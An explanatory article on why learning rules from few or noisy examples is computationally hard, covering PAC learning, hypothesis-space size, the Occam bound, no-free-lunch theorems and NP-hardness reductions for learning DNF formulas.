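# Why learning general rules from few and noisy examples is computationally hard

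## What a learner is given, what it must find, and what counts as hard

Induction is the inference of a general rule from particular examples. A spam filter uses it to derive a rule for identifying junk mail from messages that people have already sorted, and a doctor uses it to learn from past patients which signs point to a disease. Computational learning theory, a branch of computer science that took its present form in the 1980s, studies how much data and computation induction requires.

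Kearns, Li and colleagues explain the problem in *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning* with a task about animals. A version with ten attributes is small enough to write out here. Each animal becomes ten yes/no answers, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The learner, an algorithm, gets the five rows below without the animals' names. The label is 1 if the animal is a lion and 0 if not, and the learner must find a rule that tells lions from other animals.

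| Animal | mammal | large | claws | four legs | mane | wings | flies | walks on two legs | wild | in a circus | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild male lion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circus lioness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Circus horse | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wild eagle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
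| House cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An *example* is one row of the table and consists of an input, described by its attributes, and a label. The *target* is the true rule that produced the labels. A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that assigns a label to every possible input. Ten yes/no answers allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 inputs, so a hypothesis here also labels the 1,019 inputs that are not in the table. The *hypothesis space*, H, is the set of all hypotheses the learner considers. A hypothesis is *consistent* if it agrees with every example seen so far.

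H usually contains rules of a single form. Three such families matter most below, and each contains a rule consistent with all five animals.

A *conjunction* is a list of conditions that must all hold, where each condition is an attribute or its negation. "Is a mammal, is large, has claws and has four legs" is a conjunction that fits the table.

A *halfspace* compares a weighted sum of the attributes with a threshold. For example, a halfspace that recognizes lions could give an animal one point each for being a mammal, being large, having four legs and having a mane, and two points for having claws, then output 1 if the total is at least five. The male lion scores six, the lioness five, the horse and the cat four each, and the eagle two. The extra point for claws is needed because with equal weights the lioness and the horse would both score four, and no threshold could separate them.

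A *parity* rule picks out a fixed subset of the attributes and outputs 1 when an odd number of them are 1. For example, the subset could be "mane" and "in a circus". The male lion has a mane but is not in a circus, and the lioness is in a circus but has no mane, so the rule outputs 1 for both. It outputs 0 for the horse, which has both attributes, and for the eagle and the cat, which have neither. These outputs match every row of the table, even though the rule makes no sense as zoology.

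Consistency, then, is no guarantee of a good rule. What matters is how a hypothesis does on inputs outside the table. Suppose that animals turn up at random, following some probability distribution D over the inputs. If c is the target, the *error* of a hypothesis h is the probability that h gives the wrong label to an animal drawn from D:

$$\mathrm{err}(h) = \Pr_{x \sim D}\,[\,h(x) \neq c(x)\,]$$

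A wild lioness has no mane and is not in a circus, so the parity rule labels her 0, while the conjunction and the halfspace both label her 1. If wild lionesses make up 3% of D, the parity rule has an error of at least 3%. The same hypothesis can be good under one distribution and bad under another. For example, Kearns and colleagues remark that claws might be enough to identify the lions if D included only circus animals.

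### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) set the standard for what a learner must achieve, now called PAC learning, for "probably approximately correct". In its usual modern form, the target may be any rule in H, and D may be any distribution, unknown to the learner. The learner receives two small numbers, ε and δ, and draws examples independently from D. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must output a hypothesis whose error, measured on D, is at most ε. An *efficient* PAC learner must also finish in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the number of attributes n, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ.

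The two allowances cover different kinds of bad luck. Very small lions may exist but be so rare that none appears among the examples. The learner will then wrongly keep "is large" as a condition, and ε allows for the resulting errors, since such lions will be just as rare in future. Or every lion in the sample may happen to be a circus animal that walks on two legs. A rule based on that sample could be badly wrong, and δ limits how often this may happen.

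Valiant's own definition was narrower. The learner saw only positive examples, though it could also ask an oracle whether inputs of its choice were positive. Its rule could miss some positive cases but could never accept a negative one. The error and the chance of failure were both limited to 1/h, though Valiant noted that using two separate numbers would be more precise. The main departure was to tolerate some error. Valiant pointed out that polynomially many positive examples cannot reliably determine even a single conjunction exactly, but they can determine it approximately.

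Conjunctions show the definition at work. Kearns and colleagues describe a learner that begins with every attribute and every negation on its list, and strikes out whatever a positive example contradicts. The male lion in the table removes half of the twenty conditions. The lioness then removes "has a mane", "is wild", "does not walk on two legs" and "is not in a circus". What remains is a large mammal with claws and four legs that has no wings and cannot fly. The learner never looks at a negative example, and each positive one costs it a single pass through the attributes. It meets the PAC standard after

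$$\frac{2n}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln 2n + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

positive examples. For ten attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to 1,199, which is more than the number of possible inputs and so not much of a bargain. For twenty attributes it is 2,674, when the number of possible inputs has passed a million.

### Examples and computing time

People may call a rule "hard to learn" because learning it takes many examples or because extracting it from the examples takes a lot of computing. *Sample complexity* is the number of examples a learner needs to reach a stated accuracy, regardless of computing time. Running time is the number of steps the learner then spends on those examples. A learner with unlimited time could try every hypothesis in H and keep one that fits the examples. For many families of hypotheses, a modest number of examples would make this method reliable, but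 H might be far too large for any computer to search.

More examples can also reduce the computation needed to learn a rule. In *More data speeds up training time in learning halfspaces over sparse vectors*, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz gave a family of rules for which, under certain hardness assumptions, an efficient learner needs more examples than a learner with unlimited computing time would.

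Theorists judge whether a computation takes too long by how the number of steps grows with the input size n. A computation runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps stays below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³, and in *exponential time* if it grows like 2ⁿ, doubling each time n goes up by one. At n = 100, n² is 10,000 steps, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. Theorists usually treat a computation as feasible if it runs in polynomial time.

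P is the class of yes/no problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP is the class for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, however long it takes to find one. The standard example of an NP problem is *satisfiability*, or SAT, which is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. In the version called 3-SAT, the formula is a series of clauses that must all hold, and each clause is an "or" of three variables or their negations.

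A *reduction* from problem A to problem B quickly translates every instance of A into an instance of B, so that a fast algorithm for B would also solve A. A problem is *NP-hard* if every problem in NP reduces to it. 3-SAT is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would prove that P = NP. Learners draw random examples and may toss coins, so results about them usually involve a third class, RP. A problem is in RP if some randomized polynomial-time algorithm always answers no when the correct answer is no, and answers yes with probability at least 1/2 when the correct answer is yes.

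Nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 settled an algebraic analogue of the question. *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. Valiant wondered in 1984 whether P = NP would make all interesting families learnable, and Kearns and colleagues state that it would make every reasonable family learnable. Proofs that a family is hard to learn therefore have to start from an unproved assumption, often that RP ≠ NP.

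NP-hard problems need not take fully exponential time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT on n variables requires at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant c > 0. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm that runs in $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ time, ignoring polynomial factors, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. For large enough n, this is less than any $2^{cn}$ but still far more than any polynomial. The algorithm does not help in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

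### Proper and improper learning

So far a hypothesis has had the same form as the target. A *proper* learner must output a hypothesis of that form, so if the target is a conjunction, the output must be a conjunction. An *improper* learner may output any rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently.

An intractable learning problem can become easy if the learner may express its answer in a different form. One example is learning rules such as "a lion has at least five of these twelve attributes", in which every listed attribute counts equally. Kearns and colleagues report that no efficient learner can find rules of this form unless RP = NP. But every such rule is a halfspace, and halfspaces can be learned efficiently if the learner may give the attributes unequal weights.

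*Computational Complexity of Binary Classification*, a 2026 blog post, uses a reduction from 3-SAT to show why proper learning can be hard. The inputs are 3-SAT clauses, and each hypothesis is a true/false assignment to n variables that labels a clause 1 if it satisfies the clause and 0 otherwise. Given a formula with m clauses, the reduction gives a proper learner examples drawn uniformly from those clauses, all labeled 1, and sets the allowed error ε below 1/m. An assignment that fails even one clause has an error of at least 1/m, so a successful learner must return an assignment that satisfies them all. If no such assignment exists, we can quickly check that the learner's output fails some clause. An efficient proper learner would therefore put 3-SAT, and hence all of NP, in RP.

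An improper learner can avoid this difficulty. Only about 8n³ different clauses exist on n variables, so it can record the label of each clause it sees in a lookup table. The table predicts labels well without containing a solution to the formula. This method is fast but needs more examples, since it may have to see most of the 8n³ clauses, whereas a learner with unlimited computing could find a good setting of the variables from a number of examples roughly proportional to n.

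The distinction between proper and improper learners hardly matters for sample complexity. According to the same post, if an improper learner can learn a family from polynomially many examples, so can a proper one. This holds even in *agnostic* learning, where there may be no rule in H that fits the data and the learner aims to do nearly as well as the best rule in H. Nobody knows of a comparable test for computing time that would separate the easy families from the hard ones.

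### Hard at worst and hard on average

A problem is hard in the *worst case* if every fast algorithm fails on some inputs, which may be rare and contrived. It is hard on *average* if fast algorithms fail on typical inputs drawn at random. The gap is wide for the Subset Sum problem, which is to decide whether some of n given numbers add up to a given total. According to *Solve worst-case Subset Sum faster than O\*(2^{n/2})*, an entry in an online list of open problems, the best algorithms take about $2^{n/2}$ steps in the worst case and about $2^{0.29n}$ on random instances. For a hundred numbers, that is roughly a quadrillion steps compared with half a billion.

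NP-hardness describes the worst case, and so do most of the results about learning that theorists derive from it. In the reduction from 3-SAT, for example, the learner's examples come from whatever formula someone wants to solve. Kearns and colleagues state that each hardness proof in their survey constructs one particular distribution on which every efficient learner fails, and that learning may still be possible on easier distributions. In one of their examples, certain "or"s of conjunctions in which no attribute appears twice are NP-hard to learn in general, but an efficient algorithm learns them when positive and negative examples are both uniformly distributed.

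Cryptography needs the stronger kind of hardness, since a cipher that an attacker can break for half of its keys is useless. Valiant observed that if a cipher resists an attacker who can choose messages and see them encrypted, then no efficient learner can learn the encryption function from examples, although anyone with the key can compute that function quickly.

Three difficulties increase the computation that induction requires. There are far more candidate rules than any computer can test one at a time. A handful of examples is consistent with many of those rules, just as the five animals were consistent with a conjunction, a halfspace and a parity rule. And when some of the labels are wrong, even the target rule disagrees with part of the data, so a learner can't reject a hypothesis for a single mistake.

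## The size of the hypothesis space

A rule on $n$ yes/no attributes labels each of the $2^n$ possible inputs 0 or 1. Each label is independent of the others, so there are $2^{2^n}$ possible rules. For the ten attributes in the lion table, there are $2^{1024}$ rules, or about $1.8 \times 10^{308}$.

The families of rules introduced above are far smaller. A conjunction can require each attribute, require its negation or ignore it, which gives 3ⁿ conjunctions, or 59,049 for ten attributes. (A conjunction that requires both an attribute and its negation always outputs 0, which adds one more rule.) A parity rule either includes or omits each attribute, so there are 2ⁿ parities, or 1,024 for ten attributes. Halfspaces are harder to count because many different weights produce the same rule, but Dietterich, in *Machine Learning*, cites a proof that there are at most $2^{n^2}$ of them. For ten attributes,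 this bound is about 10³⁰.

The numbers of possible programs and causal graphs also grow quickly. There are $2^L$ strings of L bits, so each extra bit doubles the number of candidate programs, and a 100-byte program is one of about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ strings of its length. A causal graph uses arrows to show which variables directly influence which others, with no loops. If d variables are in a fixed order and arrows run only from earlier variables to later ones, each of the d(d−1)/2 pairs may have an arrow or not, so there are at least $2^{d(d-1)/2}$ graphs. That is at least 3.5 × 10¹³ graphs for ten variables and 1.6 × 10⁵⁷ for twenty.

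### Why a learner needs a bias

A learner that excludes nothing in advance starts with all $2^{1024}$ rules on ten attributes. The five animals in the table fix five labels, which leaves $2^{1019}$ rules. The set of hypotheses consistent with the examples is called the *version space*.

The wild lioness is not in this learner's table. Every rule in the version space that labels her 1 has a counterpart that labels her 0 and matches it on the other 1,023 inputs. Exactly half the rules in the version space therefore label her 1, and the same is true for every other animal outside the table. More examples don't change this for the inputs still unseen. Even after 1,023 different inputs, two rules remain, and they label the last input differently.

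The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that a learner must have some basis, other than the data, for choosing among consistent hypotheses. This basis is called its *inductive bias*. Mooney distinguishes two forms in *Inductive Classification*. A language bias excludes some rules from H, and a search bias makes the learner prefer some consistent members of H to others. The conjunction learner described earlier has both, since it considers only conjunctions and keeps the consistent one with the most conditions.

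A common search bias is to prefer the simplest rule that fits, but which rule is simplest depends on how the inputs are described. *Limitations*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, shows this with three attributes x, y and z. Replace them with a, b and c, where a is the parity of all three, b is the parity of x and y, and c is the parity of y and z. The new attributes carry the same information, but the parity of x, y and z, which needed a large decision tree, is now just "a", and the trivial rule "y" has become the parity of a, b and c.

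### The no-free-lunch theorem

The tie over a single unseen input extends to whole algorithms. Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, showed that, loosely speaking, any two learning algorithms each do better than the other on unseen inputs for the same number of targets. This is a *no-free-lunch theorem*. By this count, cross-validation, which tests algorithms on examples held back from training and keeps the one with the fewest errors, is no better than anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one with the most errors.

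Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the argument with bowls of oatmeal, which may be hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not. The learner has tasted six of the eight possible kinds. Each of the other two may be tasty or not, which gives four combinations. Whatever the learner predicts, one combination makes both predictions right, two make one of them right, and one makes both wrong. Every learner's error on these two kinds, averaged over the four combinations, is therefore 1/2.

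Critics have attacked the theorem because its average gives all four combinations equal weight. If all labelings are equally likely, each unseen label is a coin toss, whatever the learner has already seen. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote an earlier critique which calls this the definition of a universe "in which learning is impossible". It is unsurprising that all algorithms are equally good there. Wolpert answered that anyone who uses an algorithm must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must justify the uniform average and has not done so.

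They keep a weaker claim that needs no average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly while another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, the number of examples is at most half the number of possible inputs. For every such learner there is a target and a distribution on which its expected error is at least 1/4, although some other learner makes no errors. This makes bias unavoidable, but it does not make all algorithms equally unjustified, because many standard ones take a hypothesis space as an input alongside the data and can be judged relative to that space. PAC learning uses this relative standard, since it requires a good hypothesis only when the target is in H.

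Whether any one bias suits many real problems is an empirical question. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, argue that a preference for simplicity does. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Very few strings have a program much shorter than themselves, and at most one in 500 million can be shortened by 30 bits or more. If real labels were uniformly random, they would almost never compress by much.

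Goldblum and colleagues trained neural networks on tables of data from several fields and used them to compress the labels. On most of the datasets, the compressed file was much smaller than the raw labels, even though it included the network itself and the corrections to its predictions. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. These networks generalized too, though the tables had no spatial structure. The results are good evidence that the world is not uniformly random. They are weaker evidence of how far the shared structure extends, since people tend to collect datasets where they already expect the labels to be predictable.

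### How many rules one algorithm can learn

In *Limitations on Inductive Learning*, Dietterich (1989) fixed the number of examples, m, and asked how many different targets a single algorithm could learn from that many examples, whereas the usual question is how many examples a given hypothesis space requires. He treated every input as equally likely and counted a target as learned if at least a fraction 1 − δ of all training sets of m different inputs led the algorithm to a hypothesis with an error of at most ε.

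Dietterich tested three algorithms on all 256 rules over three attributes: a conjunction learner; ID3, which builds a decision tree (a flowchart of questions about the attributes); and back-propagation, which trains a small neural network by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its errors. He ran each algorithm on every training set of a fixed size and allowed it to mislabel one of the eight inputs. All three learned only a very small fraction of the rules. The conjunction learner did best, but he warned against ranking the algorithms on such a small case.

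The poor result for ID3 shows that a learner may be able to express a rule without being able to pick it out from a sample. ID3 learns decision trees, and any rule can be written as a decision tree, but ID3 can learn every rule only if the training set contains every possible input.

Dietterich then proved a limit for every algorithm, by counting. An algorithm makes one guess for each labeled training set. That guess is close enough to only a limited number of the rules consistent with the training set, namely those that differ from it on at most $\varepsilon 2^n$ of the $2^n - m$ unseen inputs. Multiply this number by the number of labeled training sets, and the result is the most successes an algorithm can have in total. Each learned rule uses up at least a fraction 1 − δ of the training sets that agree with it. Dividing one by the other shows that no algorithm can learn more than

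$$\frac{2^m}{1-\delta}\sum_{i=0}^{\varepsilon 2^n}\binom{2^n-m}{i}$$

rules. With three attributes, four examples, ε = 1/8 and δ = 0.1, the sum is 1 + 4 = 5 and the limit is 88 of the 256 rules. For larger n the learnable share collapses. With ten attributes, 100 different examples and ε = δ = 0.1, it is at most about one rule in 10¹⁴⁰.

Dietterich suspected that the true limit was lower still. He also inferred that people must use much more than labeled examples, since they learn well in many domains. This inference assumes that people's biases don't already favor the rules they meet, which his counting can't establish.

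### How many examples are enough

Once a bias has reduced the hypothesis space H, a short calculation gives a number of examples sufficient for learning, assuming that the labels are correct and the target rule is in H.

Call a hypothesis bad if its error is more than ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε. It agrees with m independent examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most |H| bad hypotheses. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities, a fact called the *union bound*. So the probability that any bad hypothesis at all is consistent with the m examples is at most

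$$|H|\,e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

Setting this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln |H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With that many examples, the learner may output any consistent hypothesis, because with probability at least 1 − δ no bad hypothesis is consistent with all of them. The formula does not include the distribution D, so the learner doesn't need to know D.

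*Consistent Learners, Occam's Razor* (Kanade, 2017) applies the bound to conjunctions, for which ln |H| is about n ln 3. With ten attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 140 examples. The earlier analysis of the same algorithm gave 1,199, so the reduction comes entirely from a better proof. With 100 attributes and the same ε and δ, 1,129 examples are enough to choose among about 5 × 10⁴⁷ conjunctions.

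The bound is useless unless H is restricted. If H contains all rules on ten attributes, the bound is 7,128 examples, but only 1,024 distinct inputs exist. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, from the same textbook as the x, y and z example, works through a larger case with 30 attributes, 5% error and 99% confidence. The bound there is 752 examples for conjunctions and 14.9 billion for all rules, which is about fourteen times the number of possible inputs.

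Theorists call this result the *Occam bound*, after William of Ockham and the principle that explanations should be no more complex than necessary. Singling out one member of H takes log₂ |H| bits, so if H is small, every hypothesis in it has a short description. A short description that fits a lot of data is unlikely to do so by luck. Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that any polynomial-time method for finding a nearly shortest consistent hypothesis gives an efficient PAC learner.

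Memorizing the data fails this test. Kanade describes a program that lists every example it has seen with its label and outputs 0 for everything else. The program is always consistent with the examples, but it is as long as the data. There are 2ᵐ ways to label m different inputs, so a hypothesis space that includes all such lists has ln |H| of at least 0.69m. The bound then requires m to be at least 0.69m/ε, which is impossible for any ε below 0.69, however large m is.

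A converse result shows that the logarithm reflects a real limit on learning rather than an artifact of the proof. Dietterich combined two earlier theorems to show that if an algorithm can PAC learn every rule in H, under any distribution, from a number of examples polynomial in n, then |H| is at most $2^{p(n)}$ for some polynomial p. Such an H contains a vanishing fraction of the $2^{2^n}$ possible rules as n grows.

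### Examples and search time pull apart

The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of |H|, while the time needed to test hypotheses one by one grows in proportion to |H|. At ε = 0.1, doubling the hypothesis space adds about seven examples to the bound but doubles the search time.

A single example is evidence against every hypothesis that gives it the wrong label, including hypotheses nobody has written down. A thousand examples can therefore eliminate 10⁴⁷ bad conjunctions. But a learner still has to find one of the remaining conjunctions, and if it searches by enumeration, it must check the candidates one at a time.

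The table below compares the two requirements for 100 attributes, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The last column assumes a computer that tests every hypothesis at a rate of a billion per second.

| Hypothesis space | Number of hypotheses | Examples that suffice | Years to test them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parities | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 724 | 4 × 10¹³ |
| Conjunctions | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 1,129 | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| Halfspaces | at most 2 × 10³⁰¹⁰ | 69,345 | up to 6 × 10²⁹⁹³ |
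| All rules | $2^{2^{100}}$ | 9 × 10³⁰ | more than $10^{10^{29}}$ |

The figure for halfspaces is higher than necessary because counting rules gives a bound that grows with n², while Dietterich's review gives a sharper bound that grows in proportion to n. For parities and conjunctions, a data file that fits on any phone contains enough information to identify a good rule, but exhaustive search would take thousands of times the age of the universe even in the easier case.

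A large H makes the most obvious method, enumeration, slow, but it does not prove that every method is slow. The conjunction learner avoids enumeration by striking out conditions instead of whole hypotheses.

### All programs

The least restrictive hypothesis space that a computer could use is the set of all programs. It is infinite, so ln |H| is no help, but the union bound still works if short programs get a larger share of the permitted failure probability than long ones. Write the programs so that none is the beginning of another. The weights $2^{-L}$, where L is a program's length in bits, then add up to at most 1. Allow each program of length L a failure probability of $\delta 2^{-L}$, and a consistent program of that length is trustworthy after

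$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(L \ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

examples. For a 100-byte program, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 5,576. Goldblum and colleagues use a similar bound that tolerates some errors on the training data. It can give meaningful guarantees even for neural networks with many more parameters than examples, provided that the trained network compresses well.

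Ray Solomonoff proposed in the 1960s to predict with all programs at once. In his scheme the prior probability of a string of observations x is

$$m_U(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|},$$

where U is a universal computer, one that can run any program, and the sum covers every program p that halts with output x. MathWorld's *Algorithmic Probability* explains the sum as the probability that a stream of random bits begins with a program that outputs x. To predict the next observation, the learner compares the probabilities of the possible continuations of x. Short programs count for most, but as Scholarpedia's *Algorithmic probability* notes, every computable hypothesis gets some weight. The choice of U matters only up to a constant factor, which softens the problem that simplicity depends on the language. The constant can be large, though, and with few observations it may decide the prediction.

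No computer can carry out this scheme, because some programs run forever and no algorithm can determine in general which ones. A computer can approach $m_U(x)$ from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer, adding $2^{-|p|}$ each time a program $p$ halts with output $x$. But it can't determine how far the sum still is below $m_U(x)$.

Leonid Levin's search method, from the 1970s, is computable because it looks for one program that works and limits the time each candidate gets. In each phase k, it runs every program of length L up to k for $2^{k-L}$ steps and checks whether the program has produced a solution. Shorter programs get more time, and a program that never halts runs only until its time limit. Since the weights $2^{-L}$ add up to at most 1, phase k takes at most $2^k$ steps.

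Suppose some program of length L solves the problem in t steps, including the time to check the answer. It finishes in the first phase k for which $2^{k-L}$ is at least t, and by the end of that phase the whole search has taken fewer than $4 \cdot 2^L \cdot t$ steps. Levin search is therefore as fast as the best program for the problem, up to a factor of about $2^L$ that does not grow with input size. This factor is about a trillion for a 40-bit program and about 7 × 10²⁴⁰ for a 100-byte program.

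## When the search can be shortened and when it cannot

With 100 attributes, no computer could test every parity, conjunction or halfspace. But if the labels are correct, an ordinary computer can find a rule that fits every example in any of these families within minutes. Each example restricts the parts of a rule, such as its conditions or its weights, and a learner can combine these restrictions without testing the rules one by one.

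### Three fast searches

The conjunction learner from the lion example keeps a list of conditions and removes any that a positive example contradicts. With four attributes, it starts with eight conditions: x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ and their negations. Here it receives four examples.

| Input (x₁x₂x₃x₄) | Label | Conditions left on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1 | x₁, x₂, not x₃, not x₄ |
| 0100 | 0 | x₁, x₂, not x₃, not x₄ |
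| 1001 | 1 | x₁, not x₃ |
| 1110 | 0 | x₁, not x₃ |

The result, "x₁ and not x₃", rejects both negative examples, although the learner ignored them. This always happens if the target is a conjunction. A positive example satisfies every condition in the target, so the learner never strikes out a condition that belongs there. Its list therefore keeps every condition in the target and rejects every input that the target rejects. For 100 attributes and the 1,129 examples that the Occam bound requires, the learner makes at most 225,800 checks.

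For parities, the learner solves equations. Let sᵢ be 1 if attribute i belongs to the target's subset and 0 if it doesn't. The label of an input is then s₁x₁ + … + sₙxₙ in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0, so every example is a linear equation in the unknowns s₁, …, sₙ. Four examples might give:

- 1100 with label 1: s₁ + s₂ = 1
- 0110 with label 0: s₂ + s₃ = 0
- 1011 with label 0: s₁ + s₃ + s₄ = 0
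- 0101 with label 1: s₂ + s₄ = 1

*Gaussian elimination* adds equations together to cancel unknowns. Adding the first and third gives s₂ + s₃ + s₄ = 1, and adding the second to that leaves s₄ = 1. The fourth equation then gives s₂ = 0, the second gives s₃ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1, so the target is the parity of x₁ and x₄. For m examples with n attributes, the method takes roughly mn² steps, or about seven million for 724 examples with 100 attributes. If several solutions remain, the learner can use any of them, because the Occam bound covers every consistent parity. The method needs correct labels, because adding equations also adds their errors.

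For halfspaces, each example is an inequality in the unknown weights. In the lion table, the circus lioness must score at least the threshold and the circus horse must score less. They share four attributes, whose weights cancel when we subtract one score from the other. What remains is

$$w_{\text{claws}} + w_{\text{two legs}} > w_{\text{mane}}.$$

*Linear programming* is the problem of finding numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities or, in its general form, the best such numbers. Known algorithms solve it in polynomial time, so a learner can find weights that fit all the examples.

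*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) surveys these methods and a way to extend them to richer families by adding attributes. For every set of up to k conditions, the learner computes whether at least one holds and treats the answer as a new attribute. The conjunction learner can then find any *k-CNF*, a rule that is an "and" of such "or"s. There are at most $(2n)^k$ new attributes, so the running time is $n^{O(k)}$, which is polynomial for any fixed k.

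### A search that is NP-hard

A *DNF* is an "or" of conjunctions, which are called its *terms*. For example, "it has a mane and claws, or it is large and wild, or it walks on two legs" is a 3-term DNF. A 2-term DNF has only one more term than a single conjunction, but Pitt and Valiant proved in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples* that for every fixed k of at least 2, no efficient algorithm properly learns k-term DNFs unless RP = NP.

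For three terms, the proof can start from graph coloring. A graph consists of points, called vertices, and edges that each join two of them. A *3-coloring* gives every vertex one of three colors so that no edge joins two vertices of the same color. Deciding whether a graph has a 3-coloring is NP-hard.

The reduction turns a graph into a set of examples with one attribute per vertex. Each vertex becomes a positive example, with a 0 in that vertex's position and 1s elsewhere. Each edge becomes a negative example, with 0s in the positions of the two vertices it joins and 1s elsewhere. A graph with four vertices and edges 1–2, 1–3, 2–3 and 3–4 gives the positive examples 0111, 1011, 1101 and 1110, and the negative examples 0011, 0101, 1001 and 1100.

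Any 3-coloring of the graph gives a 3-term DNF that fits these examples. Color vertices 1 and 4 red, vertex 2 blue and vertex 3 green. For each color, write a term that requires every attribute whose vertex has a different color:

- red: x₂ and x₃
- blue: x₁ and x₃ and x₄
- green: x₁ and x₂ and x₄

The positive example for vertex 4 is 1110. Its only 0 is in a position that the red term leaves out, so the example satisfies the red term, and the same argument works for every other vertex. A negative example could satisfy the red term only if both of its 0s belonged to red vertices, but no edge joins two red vertices.

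Conversely, any 3-term DNF that fits the examples gives a 3-coloring. To show this, we first rewrite the DNF so that no term contains a negation. Every positive example has a single 0, so a term with two or more negated attributes accepts none of them, and we can delete it. A term with exactly one negated attribute accepts at most one positive example. We can replace it with the conjunction of all the other attributes, which accepts only that example and the all-1s input, neither of which is a negative example.

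Next, each vertex gets the color of the first term that accepts its positive example. That term can't contain the vertex's attribute, which is 0 in the example. If an edge joined two vertices of the same color, their shared term would contain neither of their attributes, so it would accept the negative example for that edge. This contradicts the assumption that the formula fits the data.

The rest works as in the reduction from 3-SAT. For a graph with n vertices and m edges, we draw examples uniformly from the n + m on the list and set ε below 1/(n + m). A successful learner must return a formula that fits all n + m examples, and we can get a coloring from that formula. An efficient proper learner would therefore solve 3-coloring in randomized polynomial time.

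Allowing some extra terms doesn't help. Pitt and Valiant showed that for k of at least 4, k-term DNFs remain hard to learn even if the answer may have up to 2k − 3 terms. Servedio reports a much stronger later result. For any constant k, no efficient learner that answers with k-term DNFs can learn 2-term DNFs to an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/k (50.1% when k is 1,000), unless RP = NP.

### The same rules in another form

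The learner avoids this obstacle if it may answer with a 3-CNF, an observation Pitt and Valiant credit to R. Boppana. "(a and b) or (c and d)" means the same as "(a or c) and (a or d) and (b or c) and (b or d)". We can likewise rewrite any 3-term DNF as a 3-CNF, an "and" of "or"s that each contain one condition from each term. The extended conjunction learner finds 3-CNFs in polynomial time.

The coloring examples show why this does not solve an NP-hard problem. Every positive example has only one 0, so it satisfies "x₁ or x₂" and every other "or" of two different attributes. The learner keeps all of these, and together they mean that at most one attribute is 0. If the graph has at least four vertices, anything else the learner keeps follows from them. The rule "at most one attribute is 0" accepts every vertex example and rejects every edge example whether or not the graph has a 3-coloring,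 so the learner can classify the data perfectly without determining whether a coloring exists.

The larger hypothesis space raises the number of examples required. With 100 attributes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the Occam bound is 3,326 examples for 3-term DNFs. A 3-CNF can include any subset of the roughly 1.3 million possible "or"s of up to three conditions, so the bound for 3-CNFs is about 9.1 million examples.

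The method also slows down quickly as the number of terms grows. According to Servedio, the best known running time for any constant number of terms k is still $n^{O(k)}$, four decades after Valiant's paper. For DNFs whose number of terms s may grow with n, the best known algorithm takes $2^{\tilde{O}(n^{1/3}\log s)}$ steps (the tilde hides logarithmic factors). It rewrites the DNF as a halfspace over products of attributes and then uses linear programming.

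### Small trees, networks and regressions

Similar results apply to decision trees, a kind of rule that people use every day. A decision tree is easy to build if its size doesn't matter, since it can test every attribute, but finding a small one is harder. Thomas Hancock showed in 1989 that, unless RP = NP, no efficient algorithm can learn decision trees of size n if its answer must also be a tree of size n.

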